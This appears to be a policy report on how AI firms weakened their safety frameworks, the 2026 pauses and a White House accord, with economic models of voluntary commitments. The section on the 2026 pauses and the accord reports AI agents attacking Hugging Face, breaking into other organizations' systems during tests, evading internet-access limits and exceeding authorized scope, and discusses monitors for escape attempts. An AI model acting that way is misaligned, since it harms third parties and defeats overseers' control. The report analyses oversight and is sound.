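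| Google DeepMind | Version 2.0: no provision for comparing its risks with competitors' | Version 3.0: such comparisons can help justify deployment | It may count only the risk its model adds |
| Meta | First framework: stop development if safeguards fail | Weakened or eliminated, according to the panel | The threshold already applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat |

OpenAI kept a promise to halt but allowed itself to relax its requirements because of a rival. It said that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment, and that it would keep its own protections stricter. These are sensible limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The framework makes OpenAI's leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

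Google DeepMind's new version also removed some numbers. Version 2.0 described one threshold as substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Google belongs, had argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Google may have shared this concern.

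Under Meta's first framework, the promise to stop applied only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable the harm. It would not apply if someone could already get the same dangerous help from another model. Meta's promise therefore already depended on what other companies offered before the change that the panel criticized.

All of these provisions rely on what the companies call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. The idea makes some sense, because if a rival's public model already explains how to do something dangerous, withholding a second model that explains it equally well may prevent very little harm. But the second release makes a third look harmless too. Two companies can each cite the other to justify lowering their standards, and the total risk can rise even though each step looks small.

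### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its old promise had been the best known. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But that version already had an escape clause, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections.

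Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers three situations involving competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
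- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if it needs to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

In the appendix, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely form of a dangerous race. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and the conditions require "clear" or "strong" evidence before it has a duty to delay.

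In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This commitment is hard to break because it only requires the company to consider pausing. Anthropic described the update as mostly clarification.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July 2026, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automated research. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without major help from AI.

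Progress compounds, so doubling its pace more than doubles a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the pace brings two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The July version also says explicitly that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. That is a fair reading of the original purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach at a time when the company's models are getting closer to it.

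### Would stopping alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy, and the world could become less safe.

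Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. The old thresholds had proved ambiguous, and ambiguous results did not persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that later thresholds would have required, such as RAND's highest security level for model weights, might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

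This argument is partly persuasive, because outsiders are better off knowing in advance that a company can't keep a promise than having false confidence in it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly favors honesty about constraints over "commitments that won't be followed in practice". But GovAI worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

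The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is weaker. It assumes that rivals would not slow down in response, that Anthropic's safety research would improve safety more than the delay from a pause, and that Anthropic's model would be less dangerous than the ones that overtook it. All three may be true, but Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the stricter promise before testing it. A company that wants to keep building also has an interest in believing all three, and its competitors can make the same argument about themselves.

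The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Axios noted that several prominent members of the panel share the institute's concern about catastrophic AI risk, but the change the critics describe is visible in the documents.

Anthropic added some procedures in version 3.0. It must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and admit when it thinks those risks are high in absolute terms. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, it must explain the comparison, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. These rules make a bad decision harder to hide, but they don't prevent Anthropic from making one.

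Anthropic's current position fits awkwardly with its 2024 promise in the Seoul text not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The company now writes that it cannot follow its own industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally". But companies may change their approach under the Seoul text if they explain why, and Anthropic explained itself at length. xAI and Google DeepMind made smaller changes without explaining them, which more clearly departs from what they promised about transparency.

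New laws have given the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that faces fines for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vaguer ones. This probably wasn't Anthropic's main motive, because it had already written a separate document to comply with SB 53.

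### The pauses of 2026

While their written promises were getting weaker, companies did stop some of their work. The table lists the main cases.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 7 | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
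| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Outside cyber evaluations, and for several weeks its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests |
| OpenAI, by September 25 | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, reported September 28 | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

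Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported the first of these pauses, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the large training run restarted. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

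The August 7 pause is the best candidate for a case in which a written promise affected what a company did. OpenAI used the language of its framework, in which "critical" is the level that requires a halt. But it stopped only the work that failed its stricter controls and did not halt Astra itself. On September 1 it declared that Astra had reached the critical level for cyber abilities. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

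That sequence is compatible with the framework if the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself. The framework did not prevent Astra's release, but it probably affected how the company released the model, including who could use its full cyber abilities.

Incidents explain the other pauses better. The August training pause came within weeks of OpenAI's discovery that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The September pause came within five days of an agent getting past its internet restrictions, although the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier probing of government websites. In each case the company had just learned that it could not control its systems well enough, and had public, legal and practical reasons to fix the problem before continuing.

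The frameworks were also weak on this kind of danger. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against losing control of a model were the least developed part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. Most companies described research they hoped to do. A developer whose agents had broken out of a test in July 2026 would have found few instructions in its framework about when to stop and resume.

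Anthropic's pause doesn't fit its written conditions for delay either. The company had not announced that it had a "highly capable" model, a clear lead or proof that all its rivals had strong safeguards. The pause does fit the sentence about strongly considering one, but a company in that position would probably have stopped the affected tests regardless of its policy.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. As far as the reports show, no outside accident forced it. OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results and held back the release, which is how the Seoul promise was supposed to work. But the reports link the decision to the tests, not to a threshold in the framework. OpenAI also had a strong reason to avoid another embarrassing incident after two months of them, and it might have judged the same results differently without that history.

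These pauses offer some evidence on whether a company can stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work with no guarantee that others would too, and OpenAI still released a leading model days after restarting its largest training run. But the August pauses lasted weeks, covered only part of each company's work and came close together. They provide little evidence about a year-long pause, which is closer to what Anthropic had in mind when it argued that others would race ahead.

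Since October, arguments about whether a model has reached a threshold have mattered more than the written rules. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks was nearly twice what it had been. That is close to the doubling in the company's threshold, though the threshold covers AI progress more broadly. Anthropic had not replaced its July policy by then, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Under that policy, even if a model clearly crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to delay only if the company were well ahead of its competitors, or if all of them had strong safeguards that Anthropic had yet to match.

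## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The accord mostly covers how a company should check its own safety work and includes little about particular dangers.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

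### Four layers of checks

The text is only 308 words long, by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and deployment. They cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should keep models from breaking into technical systems.
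2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company has an alarm that should go off when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. The internal team would check that the alarm works, the auditor would test it separately, and the board committee would hear about any failure.

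The table compares the accord with the commitments of July 2023.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Eight promises, some naming a definite output such as a report or a bounty | Four kinds of oversight, with no measure of whether they work well |
| Scope | Mostly new models beyond the "current industry frontier" | Frontier models, during training as well as deployment |
| Deadlines | None | None in the text; the companies agreed to some in December |
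| Verification | Outside experts help test models | Outsiders also check the company's controls |
| Publication | A report on every significant new model | None required |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord partly repairs the most serious omission of the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to test their models but not to act on the results. Companies must now fix the problems they find and report them to directors, but the text doesn't bar them from releasing a model before the problems are fixed. The National Law Review pointed out that the accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding.

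### Which layers were new, and for whom

AI Central wrote that every signatory already operated all four layers, but gave no company-by-company evidence. The companies' disclosures up to September support the claim better for some layers than for others.

| Layer | What companies already had | What was probably new |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six had published a safety framework | Controls that reliably keep agents out of other people's systems |
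| Internal team | Anthropic had risk assessment teams | A team that checks the controls themselves, at several companies |
| Outside auditor | METR had tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had testing agreements with the government | Regular checks of a company's controls, and perhaps any outside check at Nvidia |
| Board committee | OpenAI had made its safety committee an independent board committee in 2024; Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve some risk decisions | A committee that receives the auditors' reports |

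The first layer involves little new paperwork, but the companies had not shown that they could do what it requires. Besides the break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. The clause on hacking therefore covers something that at least three of the six companies had recently failed to do. All three had strong reasons to fix the problem even without the accord.

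The second layer was probably new to more of the companies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues wrote in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025) that this kind of internal checking had received comparatively little attention. Having a team that tests models for dangerous abilities doesn't automatically meet the requirement, because that team may never check whether the company's own alarms and access limits work.

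Most earlier outside work also tested models rather than controls. The closest precedent for the third layer was METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. Outside review may have been a bigger change for Nvidia, since neither METR's report on internal models nor the government's testing announcements covered the company.

The board layer could be the easiest to meet. A company only has to "designate" a committee, and stock exchange rules already require Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia to have audit committees of independent directors. Each could add AI safety to that committee's duties, although its members might know little about AI.

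### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On December 3, officials from the administration's Super Intelligence task force met the six companies and agreed on some. The White House listed SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. According to CNA and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

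- By December 31, 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls on what models can access. They are also to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for their controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

The White House's wording is weaker than that of The News International, which called these firm deadlines and wrote that the committees "must" meet. Under the White House's wording, a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had aimed for January.

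An auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January, and the published milestones include no date for a finished audit. The standards also depend on how the companies and officials define the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Semafor, noted that these areas were still not fully defined.

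Still, the verb "form" in the first deadline suggests that at least some companies did not yet have the internal team the accord describes. That counts against AI Central's claim that all four layers were existing practice, though the White House may have chosen one wording to cover all six companies.

None of the deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge any result. Anthropic and OpenAI have come closest to naming auditors, since both mentioned the accord when they announced their evaluators. Most of those evaluators have narrower jobs than the accord describes. Apollo Research's job comes close to that description, because it will study whether anyone at OpenAI would notice a model trying to escape human control. No announcement of an auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI had come to light by early December, although a company could have hired one without saying so.

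### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The best argument for it is that people other than a company's managers will check whether its safeguards work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that developers have until now been the main assessors of their own models.

Like the 2023 promises, the accord was quicker than legislation. The companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's public call to slow down, and if they meet the December deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing.

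The accord could also become the basis for a law, since the companies wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The National Law Review suggested that rules of this kind might last longer than detailed technical ones. A law that requires effective controls and independent tests, without prescribing how to build them, doesn't need rewriting every time models change.

One draft federal bill goes much further than the accord. As described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would require frontier developers to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, the government's testing center. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. Under the accord, an auditor could find that every control works as intended even if the controls are too weak.

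### The case against it

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

The more detailed criticism is about the auditors. The accord doesn't say what qualifications they need, how independent they must be or what they should test. The company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her company sells AI assurance, so stricter standards would probably bring it business, but that doesn't invalidate her question. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva that evaluators need "a viable business model". Nobody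 has settled who should fund them.

The companies are also not required to publish what the auditors find, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. An audit report may contain security details that should stay private, but a company could still publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the overall conclusion.

The accord also doesn't name anyone to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The task force has since followed up with the companies, which the 2023 text did not provide for, but the accord gives it no power to penalize them. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. That work and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into several of these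 companies may put more pressure on the signatories than the accord does.

### Would it slow the race?

Even a perfectly audited company can develop AI too fast. Gan (2026) used an economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to argue that the accord won't slow development, because it doesn't change what a company gains by going faster.

The model has three identical AI labs. Each picks a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The labs race from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. But a catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out the value of all three.

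Going slower gives safety research more time. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much danger one more month of delay removes. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A V of 1% means a month's delay lowers H by 0.01.

A lab that finishes a month sooner gains in two ways. It gets its payoff earlier, which is worth 0.25%, and it improves its chance of winning the prize, which is worth 2.5%. Its total gain is 2.75%. But it counts only a third of the danger its research adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay removes three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, the condition is:

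V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs (3) and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%). κ is how much finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (0.5).

If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, none could gain on the others, and they would take all the danger into account. They would then accept a month's delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%. The threshold is 33 times as high when they race.

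| Situation in the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% on its own | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety but still races | 75% | 54% |
| An early finish matters half as much | 8% | 49% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

None of the accord's four layers changes any number in the condition, so in the model the labs keep racing. Audits might still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% (third row), the risk falls by 21 percentage points, even though the labs spend more on capability research than before. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

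The second row bears on Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's example, the other two labs slow down somewhat and the risk falls, but only by about a quarter as much as under a common rule. However, the model treats all labs as equally dangerous, while Anthropic worries that the least careful ones would take the lead. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, slight restraint by one lab could lead the others to speed up.

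### What would overturn the prediction

The figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. With a starting risk of 25%, racing is still faster than a common rule, but the gap in risk between them shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the race lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the 50% figure. These limits make the numbers less reliable, but they don't give the labs a reason to slow down because of the accord.

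That conclusion comes mostly from Gan's assumption that the accord can affect safety work but leaves every lab free to choose its own speed. This matches the accord's text, but the accord might work differently in practice.

It could, for example, make finishing first less valuable if large customers refused to buy from a company that had failed an audit. The table shows that labs slow down a great deal when finishing first is worth half as much. But customers would have to know the audit results, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

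In the model, labs would also slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, since none could then get ahead. The accord's regular meetings are unlikely to have this effect because they are supposed to cover safety standards. A law that only made the four layers compulsory would not slow the labs either, because they would still choose their own speed.

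The accord could most plausibly slow development through its promise to fix problems. If an auditor found that a company's controls did not work, and the board committee stopped training until they were fixed, the company would lose time. The labs in Gan's model can't respond like this, because each picks one research share and keeps it throughout. A few short pauses would not slow development nearly as much as his common rule would, but they would show that the accord affected speed.

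## Why firms promise what they already do

Most of what AI companies have promised since 2023 matched something that at least one leading company was already doing. Even companies that mean what they say and keep every promise have reasons to sign modest commitments and avoid demanding ones, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that they wanted credit for nothing.

### Signing a promise and keeping it

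A company first decides whether to sign. Signing can improve its reputation, give it influence over later rules and perhaps delay a stricter law. In return, the company has to pay for any move from its existing practice to the promised level. It signs if:

benefit of signing > cost of moving from existing practice to the promised level

Later it decides whether to keep its word. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can still lose customers, staff or a lawsuit if someone finds out. It keeps the promise if:

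chance of detection × penalty > cost of keeping the promise

In a made-up example, three firms stand at levels 3, 5 and 8 on a safety scale. Each gains 2.5 from signing and loses 1 for each level it moves up.

| Promised level | Firms that sign | Levels of effort added in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All three | 0 |
| 5 | All three | 2 |
| 7 | The firms at 5 and 8 | 2 |
| 9 | The firm at 8 | 1 |

When the promise is at level 5, the weakest firm gives up 2 to gain 2.5, and the other two give up nothing. At level 7, the weakest firm would have to give up 4, so it does not sign, while the middle firm gives up 2 and signs. At level 9, signing is worthwhile only for the strongest firm.

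If the signers keep their word, compliance is perfect in every row, so checking only whether firms kept their promises would not distinguish a promise that added two levels of effort from one that added none. A more demanding promise doesn't reliably produce more effort either. Only one firm would sign a promise at level 8, and because it already works at that level, the promise would add no effort.

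Suppose that keeping a promise costs a firm 2 and that breaking it brings a penalty of 10 if anyone notices. The firm will break its promise if the chance of detection is 10%, because the expected penalty of 1 is less than the cost of keeping it, but will keep it if the chance is 30% and the expected penalty is 3. The break-even point is 20%. A firm that already does what it promised has no extra costs, so it will keep its promise even if nobody is watching.

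Weak checks also change who signs. At 10% detection, the firm at level 3 could sign a promise at level 9, do nothing about it, and expect to gain 2.5 and lose 1. All three firms would sign almost anything. At 30%, the expected loss from signing without complying exceeds the gain, so only firms that intend to comply will sign. A long list of signatures can therefore mean that a promise requires little, or that nobody expects to have to keep it.

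### Why good compliance can be bad evidence

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Some had found that states usually keep their treaties with little need for punishment, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states mostly choose to sign treaties that require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway.

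They compared this to a school board member who cuts music budgets, then decides that rehearsals are a waste of money because the orchestras make about as many mistakes at concerts as before. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse can pick easier music, so counting mistakes is useless unless she also knows how hard the pieces were.

Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Additional effort is nearly the same idea applied to companies. Downs and colleagues suggested estimating depth from the situation at signing or from the trend before it. The choice of baseline matters for AI because companies were already testing and publishing more by mid-2023. Comparing their later work with their work at signing would credit the promise with growth that was probably coming anyway.

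Deeper agreements also need stronger penalties. In one calculation by Downs and colleagues, two states each charge a 100% tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but as in the made-up example, a promise that costs more to keep needs a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty.

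AI companies have no good equivalent of a retaliatory tariff, which hurts the state that breaks a trade agreement. Some now allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival does, but this would mostly endanger the public rather than the rival.

Downs and colleagues objected to treating good compliance with shallow agreements as a sign that states would comply with demanding ones. They did not object to shallow agreements themselves, because a small change by many states can be worth having.

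### Doing a little to avoid a law

Signing a voluntary promise can be worth money to a firm if the promise can prevent a strict law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which consumers must pay to get involved in politics, and firms can discourage them from doing so by voluntarily improving their behavior.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a strict law would be worth 6 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4, so they would campaign. If firms voluntarily provide benefits worth 2.5, the law would add only 3.5, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers don't campaign. They get a real benefit from the firms, but less than half of what the law would have provided.

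This theory allows for more additional effort than the shallow-treaty argument does, because firms have to offer enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble. It also predicts that firms will do more when the threat of regulation is stronger. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases where more people belonged to conservation groups, the study's measure of the threat.

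Modest voluntary programs seem to weaken demand for regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, relatively modest voluntary environmental programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

That last finding gives the industry a reason to prefer commitments that are easy to meet. In the made-up example, a promise at level 5 and one at level 7 add the same effort, but only the easier one gets all three signatures. A government that wants to announce an industry-wide deal also prefers easy commitments. The July 2023 commitments fit this pattern, since the signatories left out rules on open release, where Meta and its rivals differed.

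The experiments were about the environment, and people may react differently to promises about AI. There is also no direct evidence that the White House signatories were trying to prevent a law. They agreed to a text that presented the commitments as a first step toward binding rules. A company could sign it whether it wanted those rules or hoped they would never follow.

### When rivals act together

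In a competitive industry, how much a firm loses by keeping a commitment depends on what its rivals do as well as on the firm itself. When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users about text watermarks, for example, it was worried about losing users to rivals that might not watermark their text.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that companies may underinvest in safety because each fears falling behind its competitors. All of them might prefer that everyone invest more, yet none wants to go first. They thought companies were more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so and gain more from succeeding together. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone, gains little by cheating, and would suffer if everyone cheated.

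A joint promise can help with this. Suppose that in the made-up example each level costs only 0.5 when all three firms move together, because none loses customers to a laxer rival. A promise at level 7 now costs the weakest firm 2 and the middle firm 1. All three sign, and the total effort added rises from 2 levels to 6. This is the best economic argument for joint promises between competitors. But if the others cheat, the saving disappears and the weakest firm faces a cost of 4 for a benefit of 2.5, so it needs some way to see what its rivals are doing.

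*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar race using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. Developers could work safely or take risks to move faster. Punishing all risky work sometimes made society worse off by slowing development that would have been worth the risk. Results were better when developers could choose whether to pledge to work safely, and their peers or the government punished those who broke a pledge.

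That result depends on the sanction. The 2023 commitments let companies choose their promises but had no sanction for breaking them, so the model offers little support for the commitments as written. It better supports letting companies choose their promises and then enforcing them.

### Chemical companies that promised to do better

Older industries have a longer record of making such promises. Nash studied environmental codes written by trade associations and found that the codes emerged in industries that citizens and governments considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The American chemical industry had that reputation in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

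In October 1989 the US chemical industry's main trade association created a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, such as pollution prevention and emergency planning, but set no pollution limits. Members assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox studied the program's first years in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

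King and Lenox used a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and type of business. In the sample, 130 companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

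Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known or more dependent on chemicals. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also polluted more than similar companies outside, so they were not clean firms promising what they already did. The finding fits the version of the example in which firms sign because nobody is likely to catch them. King and Lenox suggested that a common standard could work as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad performers harder to tell apart.

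Members then improved no faster than other companies. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. With that control, however, the comparison can detect an effect only through companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox's results are most safely read as no evidence of a benefit, rather than as evidence that the program did harm.

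The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the program would have looked like a success without nonmembers for comparison. Similarly, the amount of safety work AI signatories have added since 2023 can't show what they would have done without the promises.

The study has some limitations. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox also explained only a small part of the differences in how fast companies improved. They measured toxic releases, but the codes also covered other things, such as worker safety.

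By 2002 the industry had tightened the program, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. A voluntary program can therefore get stricter over time, though this one took more than a decade and evidence that embarrassed the industry to do so.

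### Power companies that joined early or late

Electric utilities had a clearer political motive. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases, and the industry responded with a voluntary program called Climate Challenge. The Department of Energy, its government partner, wrote on the program's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. It faced no penalty for missing the target and could leave the program at any time.

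Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared utilities that joined at the official launch in March 1995 with those that joined later or never joined. They estimated what made a utility likely to join, then used those estimates when comparing changes in carbon dioxide emissions. The table shows their study alongside the one on chemical companies.

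| | Responsible Care | Climate Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 1,500 chemical companies, 1987–1996 | 132 utilities, 1995–2000: 62 early joiners, 21 late joiners, 49 outside |
| What members agreed to | Six codes of management practices | A target of each utility's own choosing, with yearly reports |
| Who joined | Large, well-known companies that polluted more than similar ones | Early: large utilities under political pressure that had invested more in pollution control. Late: utilities that had invested less than those outside |
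| Result | No evidence that members improved faster | No significant difference overall; early joiners reduced emissions more than outsiders |

The early joiners most closely resemble companies that promise what they already do. They had spent more on controlling air pollution before the program started, so joining cost them less. They could also hope for a reward, because the Department of Energy had suggested that recorded cuts might count toward any later legal requirement. Early joiners reduced their emissions more than utilities outside the program, so they may have made additional effort beyond their existing practice. But companies that were already getting cleaner might have continued to do so without the program.

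Late joiners had a different reason to sign. Nine months after the launch, an advocacy group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Signing protected a utility from this kind of criticism even if the utility changed nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho called this "symbolic cooperation" and found no significant difference in emissions between late joiners and utilities that had not joined.

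Wang and colleagues later scored the AI companies that signed in July 2023 higher than those that signed in September, a seemingly similar pattern. But they didn't measure how much any company had changed since signing, so the scores can't show whether the later group signed merely for appearances.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

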